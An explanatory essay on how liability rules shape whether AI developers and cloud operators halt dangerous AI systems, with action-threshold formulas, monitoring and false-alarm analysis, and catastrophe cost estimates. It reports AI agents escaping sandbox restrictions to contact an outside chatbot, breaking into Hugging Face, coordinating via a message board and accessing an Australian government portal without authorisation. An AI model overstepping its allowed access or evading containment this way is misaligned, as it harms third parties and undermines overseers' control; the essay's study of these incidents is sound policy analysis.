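# Liability and the incentives of AI infrastructure operators to prevent catastrophes

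## Who runs AI infrastructure, and what liability is for

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. In AI infrastructure, it concerns the companies that build large AI systems and the companies that run the data centres those systems use. When such a system causes serious damage, liability law determines how much of the loss these companies pay and how much the people they harmed must bear. It also affects safety beforehand. An operator is a company with practical control over a running AI system or the computing facility it runs on. Operators can often lower the risk of a disaster by pausing the system, isolating it or securing it better. They pay for these precautions, but most of the harm prevented would have fallen on others.

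### An alert at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools) was training at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on an exercise that required it to identify a person from clues in a blog post without access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent got round the restriction and sent questions to another company's public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and nobody was sure whether it ought to have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer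 had acknowledged the alert.

The questions themselves seem to have done no damage, but OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved. This was the company's second pause, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The first lasted two weeks and followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

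Pauses like these are expensive, though none of the coverage estimates their cost. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a frontier training run would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Leaving a cluster that size idle for two weeks would lose about 20 million chip-hours. An operator can use the chips for other work during a pause, so falling behind competitors may hurt it more than the lost chip time.

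OpenAI staff had earlier made the opposite choice. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board to communicate and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone higher up, according to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the break-in at Hugging Face came weeks later. The May decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because a developer that stopped for every oddity would never finish a run.

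In August OpenAI replaced some of that discretion with a rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately. If that rule already covered the September run, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

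### Who can see a problem, and who can stop it

Other companies besides OpenAI might have acted. Developers often rent their computers from a cloud provider, which may in turn rent the building from a data-centre owner. Business customers use the finished model, and it may harm outsiders who have never dealt with any of these companies. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Google does by both developing models and running a cloud.

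| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model outputs, its own monitoring alerts | One run, one model, or everything it operates |
| Cloud provider | The customer's identity, chips rented, hours used, power and network load | The customer's whole account; a particular model only if it can inspect code or data |
| Data-centre owner that only lets the building | Power draw, cooling, who enters | Power or connections, probably for other tenants too |
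| Business customer | Its own requests and the answers it gets | Its own use of the model |
| Outside victim | Usually nothing until harm arrives | Nothing beyond its own defences |

Heim and colleagues, who give the fullest account of the cloud provider's position, propose that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks keep records and check identities for financial regulators. Providers already collect billing details, and they log power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their clusters running properly. Their systems are designed so that they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. But they can probably tell a large training run from a model answering users by the hardware figures alone. Classifiers sorted AI workloads with 95% accuracy in one research setting, though Heim and colleagues warn that working data centres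 are messier and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer.

None of this would have helped much in September. A large cluster handles so much traffic that its operator would almost certainly not notice a few dozen short messages to a chatbot. A cloud provider could also know that a customer was training a very large model without knowing that it had just got out.

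The provider is in a stronger position to stop a dangerous model, because it controls the hardware and can revoke the customer's account, as providers routinely do. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this to a bank freezing an account, in that access ends in real time. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not yet single out one dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider acting alone may therefore have to cut off harmless services along with the harmful one.

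Even the developer does not always see what its AI system does. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, and told the Australian government, the injured party, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

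American cloud providers also have no general federal duty to check what their customers are doing. Heim and colleagues based their example on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which would have required providers to report foreign customers' largest training runs. The Trump administration has repealed that order.

### The legal terms

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The May decision is a clear example. OpenAI would have lost time and computing power by halting, while much of the damage from continuing fell on Hugging Face. A company that considers only its own losses will pause too rarely, even if its managers are careful.

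Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, can make the company pay for some of that damage. Strangers can sue too, because the duty of care does not depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in the United States, a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.

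The ordinary standard for such a case is negligence, under which the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Courts look at expert opinion, earlier cases and industry practice, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely also show the jury the company's own thirty-minute rule. A developer that took reasonable care both in containing the model beforehand and in halting the run would owe nothing, even if the worm escaped and did damage.

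Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities. Strict liability rewards precautions that a court would never think to ask about, since the operator gains from every accident avoided. Negligence leaves more room for activities that are useful but cannot be made perfectly safe. Scholars disagree about which rule suits AI. Ramakrishnan, in a separate article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, offers a qualified defence of negligence, while Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants strict liability for developers when a catastrophe happens or nearly happens.

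A court that finds a company liable orders it to pay damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. If an intrusion costs $10 million to repair, the award is $10 million. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but they generally reserve them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, such as knowingly ignoring a serious danger.

Liability payments compensate people after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying them changes what companies do beforehand. An article in Lawfare describes this second purpose in economic terms, as getting producers to take the precautions that cost less than the damage they prevent.

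Compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate purposes, and a policy can serve one without the other. A disaster fund paid for by taxpayers would compensate victims but give the operator no reason to be careful. A fine paid to the treasury would give the operator a reason to be careful but leave victims uncompensated. The distinction hardly matters for an ordinary accident, because one payment serves both purposes. It matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because money cannot restore thousands of lives and the company may not have enough to compensate everyone. Most of the value of liability therefore has to come from preventing disasters.

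### Choosing who should pay

If liability is meant to prevent harm, it should fall on someone who can do something about that harm. In the standard version of this idea, from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, the cost of an accident should fall on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. This party is the "cheapest cost avoider", which many writers call the "least-cost avoider".

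*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, illustrates the idea of the cheapest cost avoider with a steam train whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the fires cost $100,000 a year. A spark guard on the engine would cost the railway $60,000, and growing clover, which burns less readily, would cost the farmer $20,000 in lost income. The farmer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If he bears the losses, he prevents them by planting clover for $20,000. If the railway must pay, it fits the guard for $60,000, unless it can pay the farmer to plant clover instead. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that where such bargains cost nothing and are easy to make, the parties will take the cheapest precaution whoever the law makes liable.

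For AI, the usual candidate for least-cost avoider is the developer, which trains the model, knows its weaknesses and receives the alerts. Trout cites several studies that find developers to be the least-cost avoiders, increasingly so as models act more autonomously. (Trout uses "operator" more narrowly, for whoever runs the developer's model.) Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, distrusts the cheapest-cost-avoider test because it tends to pick the last human in the chain, such as a doctor or a loan officer, who has little control over the system. Segal would put liability on the party best placed to observe and govern the risk at scale, based on control over training data, model design and monitoring. In most cases, that party would also be the developer.

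Business customers are sometimes the better party to hold liable. The Cato Institute's *AI providers should not be liable* argues that a brokerage with its own compliance department can prevent breaches of securities law at lower cost than the company that made the model. That is persuasive for securities law, but a brokerage cannot halt a training run. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model of AI systems that state falsehoods to show that holding the businesses that use AI liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. A similar test is worth applying to any party, because liability that doesn't change anyone's conduct transfers money without preventing harm.

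The case for focusing on cloud and facility operators rests on their ability to shut an AI system down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the infrastructure on which an AI system depends as the key to containing it, and a developer may be unable or unwilling to act. If a thief runs a stolen model on rented chips, the developer's knowledge of the model won't stop it, and the company renting out the chips may be the only one that can. In the September case, though, the speed of the shutdown controls was hardly the obstacle. A human reviewer was reached 18 minutes after the outside contact, but the company, which already had the controls, took another two and a half hours to halt the system. OpenAI itself had called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do in its earlier account of the Hugging Face break-in.

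For most warnings, then, the developer looks like the cheapest cost avoider, but the cloud provider looks like the better choice when the developer has lost control. Coase's point makes the choice between them matter less, because developers and cloud providers already have contracts with each other. A developer that is liable for all the damage from a disaster, and able to pay for it, has good reason to pay its provider for a faster and more selective switch. Members of the public have no such contract and cannot pool their money to pay for a pause in a run they don't know about.

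Companies still largely decide for themselves how worrying a signal must be before they stop a system. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to AI incidents, describes emergency shutdown as a quick intervention to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe, but says that work on where to set the threshold for action had barely begun. An operator left to itself will set this threshold by comparing what a halt costs with what it stands to lose by continuing. Liability can change only the expected loss from continuing, so the practical question is how much an operator must expect to pay before it will act when the public would want it to.

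## When prevention pays for the operator

Halting costs the operator money immediately, even if the alarm is false, while continuing costs it nothing unless a disaster follows. If one does, the operator pays as much of the damage as the law can make it pay. Halting therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of disaster is greater than the cost of the halt divided by the amount the operator would have to pay.

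### The action threshold

C is the operator's cost of prevention, and D is the size of the catastrophe, the total harm to everyone measured in money. The share borne, s, is the fraction of D that the operator expects to pay, which is 1 under full liability and lower under partial liability. The probability of catastrophe if the operator does nothing is p, and the precaution's effectiveness, f, is the fraction of that risk it removes.

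An operator that carries on expects to pay p × s × D. Halting removes the fraction f of that expected payment, so it is worth the cost when

p × f × s × D > C.

Dividing both sides by f × s × D gives the action threshold, p*, the probability above which prevention costs the operator less than the loss it expects to avoid:

p* = C / (f × s × D).

When s is 1, this is also the threshold the public would choose, as long as the halt harms nobody else, because the public suffers all of D no matter who pays for it.

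The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose a halt costs $50 million and removes 80% of the risk. (A two-week pause that loses 20 million chip-hours would cost that much at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour.) If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a fully liable operator halts once its probability passes 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm halts only when the probability passes 1 in 160, and one that bears a hundredth halts only when it passes 1 in 16.

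Now suppose staff estimate the danger at 1 in 200. Halting would remove $400 million of expected harm for $50 million, so the public would want the operator to halt. But an operator that bears a tenth of the harm would be spending $50 million to save itself an expected $40 million, so it carries on.

| Catastrophe size (D) | Threshold at s = 1 | Threshold at s = 0.1 | Threshold at s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
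| $10 billion | 0.625% | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.0625% | 0.625% | 6.25% |
| $1 trillion | 0.00625% | 0.0625% | 0.625% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because the operator's threshold depends on s and D only through their product, which is the bill the operator expects. A company that would pay a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe has the same threshold as one that would pay all of a $100 billion catastrophe. Once the bill reaches a cap, such as the value of everything the company owns, a larger catastrophe lowers the public's threshold but not the operator's. If the expected bill is under $62.5 million, the operator's threshold exceeds 100%, so it would not halt even if it were certain of disaster.

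Cheap precautions are worth taking at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a shutdown is. Suppose a filter on the model's outputs costs $1 million and removes 30% of the risk. If D is $100 billion and the operator bears a tenth of the harm, it should switch the filter on once the probability of catastrophe reaches about 1 in 3,000. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) similarly recommended a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for withdrawing the model.

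The same paper listed reasons a developer might hesitate to shut a model down, and most of them are parts of C other than computing time. Customers' products would break, which would hurt the developer's reputation. Revenue would stop during the outage, and some customers would move to a competitor. The developer could face legal trouble if its contracts did not let it withdraw the service, and less cautious rivals would keep selling in the meantime. The paper suggested remedies that included falling back to an older model, giving customers service credits and writing the right to withdraw into contracts. Halving C also halves the threshold, so these commercial arrangements can do as much for safety as doubling the operator's liability. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer can pause despite these reasons, although the first pause came only after the Hugging Face break-in.

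### The operator's own losses

A catastrophe could also destroy an operator's equipment, drive away its customers and wreck its reputation, even if no court ever ordered it to pay anyone. With O standing for these losses, the threshold becomes

p* = C / (f × (s × D + O)).

Suppose O is $5 billion and D is $100 billion, with the cost and effectiveness of the halt unchanged. An operator with no liability at all now halts at 1.25%. Making it bear a hundredth of the harm lowers this only to 1.04%. Bearing a tenth brings it to 0.42%, and full liability to 0.06%. When the share is very low, the operator's concern for its own business provides nearly all the incentive. (Wrecked equipment is already part of D, so the formula counts it twice under full liability, but the error here is tiny.)

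An operator's concern for its own business is a poor replacement for liability, though, because it needn't grow with the harm to other people. If O stays at $5 billion, an operator with no liability halts at 1.25% whether the catastrophe would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion. This concern also gives the operator less reason to protect strangers than customers. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, points out that customers who recognise a risky product will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Strangers can't put this pressure on the operator because they don't buy from it.

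Competition can weaken an operator's incentive to prevent even a disaster that would ruin it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both players whoever caused it. A player that waits gives up the prize and may still be ruined if its rival causes the disaster. The loss from a disaster therefore appears on both sides of the choice between waiting and deploying and cancels out, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't slow the race. In terms of the threshold, f is close to zero for any loss that a rival would have caused anyway.

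Damages don't cancel in this way, since a company owes them only for disasters that its own system causes. Tan finds that liability can remove the incentive to deploy too early once it reaches the combined loss of both players. As Tan accepts, courts could hardly collect after an existential disaster, so companies have to be deterred by the prospect of paying for smaller disasters with the same underlying cause. The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. Sharing the prize also slows the race in the model, and a company that expects to do decent business in second place has more reason to wait.

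### From a threshold to a date

Risk can build up over time, as a model becomes more capable or an intruder spreads through a network. A higher threshold then means a later response. Suppose the probability of catastrophe doubles at a steady pace. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm has a threshold ten times as high as the public's, so the risk must grow tenfold between the day the public would want it to act and the day it does. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. For any other share,

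delay = log₂(1/s) × doubling time.

An operator that bears half the harm from a catastrophe halts one doubling of the risk too late, and one that bears a hundredth halts 6.6 doublings too late. The cost of the halt, its effectiveness and the size of the catastrophe don't affect this delay, because they change the level of risk at which halting is worthwhile for the operator and the level at which it is worthwhile for society in the same proportion. The length of the delay depends on how fast the risk is growing. If the risk doubles every year, an operator bearing a tenth of the harm is more than three years late. If it doubles every ten minutes during a break-in, the same operator is 33 minutes late, which might be worse.

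Suppose one month of precaution costs $50 million and removes 80% of that month's risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. The risk starts at 0.0625% and doubles each month. A fully liable operator would break even on precaution in the first month. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm would wait until the fifth month, when the risk reaches 1%. Precaution in the first four months would have cost $200 million and removed $750 million of expected harm.

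The operator's own losses shorten the delay. If those losses, O, are $5 billion, an operator bearing a tenth of the harm acts 2.8 doublings later than a fully liable operator with the same O, and one bearing a hundredth acts 4.1 doublings later.

### How much to spend every year

Much precaution takes the form of standing expenses, such as security staff, monitoring and testing. The operator has to decide how much to spend on them. In the model of care that Shavell sets out, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. A company that must pay for the whole harm, h, chooses the x that minimises

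x + p(x) × h,

the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so full liability produces the right amount of care. Shavell also gives a yes-or-no version, in which care is worthwhile if x < (p − p′) × h, where p′ is the probability of harm once the company has taken care. This is the threshold rule again, with x as the cost of prevention, p − p′ as the risk removed and h as the operator's bill.

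Under partial liability, the operator minimises x + p(x) × s × D instead. A worked example needs a formula for how spending reduces risk, and a simple one is

p(x) = p₀ × exp(−x/m).

Here p₀ is the yearly risk with no spending at all, set at 1%, and m is $20 million, which means that roughly every $14 million spent halves the remaining risk. The operator keeps spending until the last dollar saves just one dollar in expected damages. Setting the derivative of its total cost to zero gives

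x = m × ln(p₀ × s × D / m),

and for a $100 billion catastrophe this is $20 million × ln(50 × s).

| Share borne (s) | Yearly spending | Remaining yearly risk | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $78 million | 0.02% | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $64 million | 0.04% | $40 million |
| 0.1 | $32 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| 0.05 | $18 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| 0.02 or less | nothing | 1% | $1 billion |

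Safety budgets can be misleading about risk. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm still spends about 40% as much on care as a fully liable one, but it leaves ten times the risk. Cutting its share of the harm from 1 to 0.1 saves the operator $46 million a year on care and raises total expected harm by $180 million.

The operator stops spending on care when its share falls to 0.02. At full liability, the first dollar of care saves it $50 in expected damages. At a share of 0.02 that dollar saves only one dollar, and at any lower share it saves less than it costs. The exact cut-off depends on the invented figures, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proved that such a cut-off exists for companies that can't pay in full. A party with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. Under strict liability, Shavell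 finds that parties with very low assets take no care, and that above some level care rises with assets. In the worked example, an operator needs more than $2 billion at stake before it spends anything.

Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a company that meets the legal standard of care owes nothing. Suppose the courts require the $78 million of spending on care that is best for society. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm would choose to be negligent, because it could spend $32 million on care and expect to pay $20 million in damages, for a total of $52 million. Once its share passes about 37%, compliance becomes cheaper, and it spends the full $78 million. Under strict liability, it would spend only $58 million at that share. Shavell's 1986 article proves more generally that negligence can produce full care from companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. But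 the court has to know the right level of spending and observe what the operator actually spent. This is difficult with a frontier AI developer, because much of the relevant care is research nobody has done before.

### How much AI to run

An operator that is careful with each system can still run too many of them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment earns the firm more, but it also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. In the model, the probability of a breach is the level of deployment divided by the sum of deployment and security spending.

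Choi's paper is mainly about how better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it when security controls lag behind, but it also models harm to outsiders. For every dollar the firm loses in a breach, its customers, partners and others lose e dollars, which the firm ignores. The firm therefore bears 1/(1 + e) of the total harm. A planner who counted everyone's losses would face the same problem with the damage multiplied by 1 + e, and would deploy less AI and spend more on security for each unit deployed. As in the bottom row of the table above, the firm's own losses can be too small to justify any spending on security, even when a planner in its position would spend.

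In Choi's example for financial services, outsiders lose as much as the firm does, so the firm's share of the loss is one half. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale, while a regulator that could limit deployment but not control security spending would choose 0.26. For retail, where outsiders lose only 30 cents for each dollar the firm loses, the two figures are 2.62 and 2.26. These numbers only illustrate the model, and Choi bases the relative losses on ordinary data breaches that cost a few million dollars each. A firm with a share of one half delays an emergency halt by only one doubling of the risk, but in this example it deploys far more than the regulator would allow.

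Several companies may each be able to make the same system safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Shavell's framework to AI agents, warns that a rule that leaves any of them free of liability encourages that company to invest too little in safety.

 

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result for a model provider that sells access to competing businesses. The provider may spend too little on safety because its fees don't capture all the value a safer model gives its customers. However, the paper excludes catastrophic risks and looks at everyday failures, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot.

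### False alarms

So far the operator has known the probability of catastrophe. In practice it has a monitor that either raises an alarm or stays silent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) separates two kinds of error: the false-alarm risk, which is the chance of flagging something safe, and the missed-detection risk, which is the chance of failing to flag something unsafe. Bayes' rule turns these error rates into the probability that the operator needs. If r is the fraction of runs that are heading for catastrophe, h the fraction of those that the monitor catches, and a the false-alarm rate on harmless runs, then after an alarm

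p = (r × h) / (r × h + (1 − r) × a).

Suppose one run in 10,000 will cause a $100 billion catastrophe unless it is stopped, and the monitor catches 90% of such runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 runs, the monitor will raise about 101 alarms on average, of which 0.9 will be real. A flagged run therefore has a 0.89% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is allowed to continue.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of catastrophe after an alarm | Operators that halt |
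|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18% | Only those with s = 1 |
| 1% | 0.89% | Those with s = 1 or 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | Those with s = 1, 0.1 or 0.01 |

More than 99% of the alarms in the middle row are false, but halting for every one is still well worth it for the public, because the 101 halts cost about $5 billion and avoid $72 billion of expected harm. A fully liable operator would tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 14% before it began ignoring the monitor. That limit falls to 1.4% for an operator bearing a tenth of the harm and 0.14% for one bearing a hundredth. Better monitoring can therefore make up for weak liability, at least in part, but the monitor must be much more accurate when the operator bears only a small share of the harm.

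Tests on present-day systems suggest that such accuracy is hard to get. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that stop and reset AI-controlled robots. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately could interrupt only about 2% to 3% of successful runs before the resets lost more time than they saved. On one of the robot systems, a real detector's break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, but its actual rate was 7.04%. This calculation counts only time lost on robot tasks, not harm to outsiders. An operator that also counted a possible catastrophe could tolerate many more interruptions.

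*CURA* (2026) tested alarms for AI agents that operate a computer. Stopping the agent at every alarm reduced the share of tasks it fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, while passing flagged tasks on for further handling avoided that loss. The same alarm threshold produced three times the false-alarm rate on runs planned by a frontier model, so an operator that tunes its monitor on one model may misjudge its alarms on the next. Staff who see many false alarms may also stop taking them seriously, which *Deployment Corrections* calls alert fatigue. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule is a sensible response, since a quick check disrupts work far less than a halt.

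### Unknown odds

At full liability, the threshold in the main example is 1 in 1,600. No operator can check a probability that small against experience. If one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, and the company trusts them equally, its average estimate is about 0.5%. That is enough to make a fully liable operator halt, but not quite enough for one that bears a tenth of the harm. The higher estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so a company that dismisses the more worried expert as an outlier is left with an estimate of 0.01%, which is too low to make it halt even at full liability.

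People may dislike not knowing the odds, as well as risk itself. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, includes this dislike in a model of liability for cases where the link between conduct and harm is unclear. Strict liability does better when harms are uncorrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer, while negligence does better when harms are correlated and the victims are numerous, which describes most AI catastrophes. The result concerns who should bear the uncertainty, and an operator deciding whether to halt still needs a numerical estimate to act on.

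### Attitudes to risk

The threshold also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that the operator treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the same assumption to keep incentives separate from insurance. A risk-averse operator has a lower threshold. Suppose a company worth $20 billion would owe $10 billion, and each halving of its wealth hurts it equally (logarithmic utility). Its threshold falls from 0.625% to about 0.45%. This change is small compared with the tenfold rise in the threshold when an operator bears only a tenth of the harm.

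Risk-averse companies buy insurance, which can preserve or weaken their incentive to take care. Shavell explains that if insurers can observe how careful a company is and price its policy accordingly, carelessness raises its premium, so the company takes the right amount of care. If insurers can't observe this, companies buy only partial cover and tend to take too little care.

### Managers and the firm

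Individual employees decide whether to halt an AI system, and they have their own costs and losses to consider. Imagine a manager who would lose a $200,000 bonus by halting a run and a job worth $2 million if the run ended in catastrophe. If halting is still 80% effective, the manager gains from it only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 12.5%. Doubling the company's damages wouldn't change that threshold unless the company also changed how it treats its managers. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) mentions firms' inability to control their employees as one reason courts still find negligence when companies have every incentive to avoid it. The OpenAI team's decision in May to let its agents carry on may have been an example. Liability can still influence such decisions indirectly, by giving a company reason to adopt a mandatory pause rule and protect the people who follow it.

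### Halting in time

Halting a system tends to be less effective the longer the operator waits. *Deployment Corrections* cites Knight Capital, an American financial firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. Halting also does little once someone has stolen a model, or the model has copied itself to machines that the developer doesn't control.

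The delay from partial liability is longer when halting becomes less effective over time. Suppose the risk doubles every month while the effectiveness of a halt halves every two months. The benefit of halting then doubles only every two months, and an operator that bears a tenth of the harm halts 6.6 months late instead of 3.3. If effectiveness halves every month, it falls as fast as the risk rises and the benefit doesn't grow at all. An operator that saw no reason to halt at the start will then never see one, however high the risk climbs.

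## How large a catastrophe to assume

An operator's estimate of the total damage, D, matters as much as its share of that damage, because the action threshold depends on the two multiplied together. There are no standard cost figures for AI catastrophes, so an estimate of D has to combine lost property and output, deaths, and damage that lasts for years. The choices made in estimating these can make the total several times larger or smaller.

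### Building the figure

Property damage and lost output are the easier losses to estimate. Analysts can value wrecked equipment at its replacement cost, and the closure of a port or hospital by the services it would have provided. Adding a destroyed machine's lost income to its price would count the same loss twice, because the price already reflects that income.

To put a dollar value on deaths, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The current figure in the US Department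 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, puts the health department's central figure at $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

Suppose an AI-driven attack on power stations and hospitals destroys $10 billion of property, stops $30 billion of output and kills 4,000 people. The thresholds are for the same halt as before, which costs $50 million and removes 80% of the risk.

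| What D includes | D | Threshold at full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Property and output only | $40 billion | 0.156% |
| The same, plus deaths at $6.6 million each | $66 billion | 0.094% |
| The same, plus deaths at $14.2 million each | $97 billion | 0.065% |
| The same, plus deaths at $21.5 million each | $126 billion | 0.050% |
| Deaths at $14.2 million, plus long-run damage discounted at 7% | $203 billion | 0.031% |
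| Deaths at $14.2 million, plus long-run damage discounted at 3% | $246 billion | 0.025% |

The long-run damage in the last two rows is $10 billion of lost output a year for 20 years, or $200 billion in total. The discount rate converts future losses into today's money, and a higher rate makes distant losses count for less. The $200 billion shrinks to $149 billion at 3% and $106 billion at 7%.

A higher discount rate can increase the estimated loss from deaths if the analyst counts years of life instead of lives. Kearsley's method divides $14.1 million by the discounted years a 40-year-old has left, which are 23.1 at a 3% rate and 13.7 at 7%. A year of life is then worth $611,000 at 3% and $1.03 million at 7%. The death of someone with ten years left would count as a loss of about $5.2 million at 3% or $7.2 million at 7%. A disaster that mostly killed old people would therefore look much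 smaller in life-years than in lives.

These official values are in dispute. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency, after decades of using about $11.7 million a life, had stopped putting a money value on deaths from fine particles and ozone. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's arguments unsupported and points out that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing lives, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate the benefits of regulation. An operator that wanted a low D could now cite a federal agency that puts no money value on deaths from two pollutants.

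### Published estimates for AI disasters

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. To rank the scenarios by severity, they put dollar figures on the 12 that were described in enough detail. Half of the figures are their own back-of-the-envelope calculations.

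| Scenario | Estimate (range) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks banks and bribes or harasses people | $3 billion ($2–5 billion) | A cautious reading of "billions of dollars" in the original story |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | An anxiety disorder in 1% more of US adults, at $2,305 each in medical costs |
| AI systems running the power grid cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion ($0.82–3.69 trillion) | 5–15% of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months, at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour |
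| Military AI systems escalate US–Chinese skirmishes | $5.5 trillion ($1–10 trillion) | Two studies of a conflict over Taiwan, with world output down 1% or 10% |
| A security system locks staff out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion ($1.28–25.4 trillion) | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion ($13.8–15 trillion) | Two estimates of the economic cost of COVID-19 |
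| Shutting down runaway automated industry brings decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | The 15% fall in world output from 1929 to 1932, applied to $111.3 trillion today |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion ($100–140 trillion) | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 each |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion ($487–600 trillion) | The average of the world's total wealth and a 2004 estimate by Richard Posner, an American judge |

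The $16.7 trillion figure is much too low for the scenario. It is 15% of one year's output, while the scenario describes decades of dislocation and possibly famine. Stix and colleagues call the figure extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss would be about $250 trillion at a 3% discount rate or $177 trillion at 7%.

One of the two pandemic estimates uses the economic cost of COVID-19, while the other puts a dollar value on deaths but leaves out lost output. The second estimate values a life at $50,000, which is 284 times lower than the Transportation Department's $14.2 million. People in poorer countries can pay less to avoid risks, which justifies some reduction for a worldwide disaster, but hardly one that large. Using $14.2 million would raise the estimate from $120 trillion to about $34,000 trillion, roughly 300 times the world's yearly output, which isn't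 believable either.

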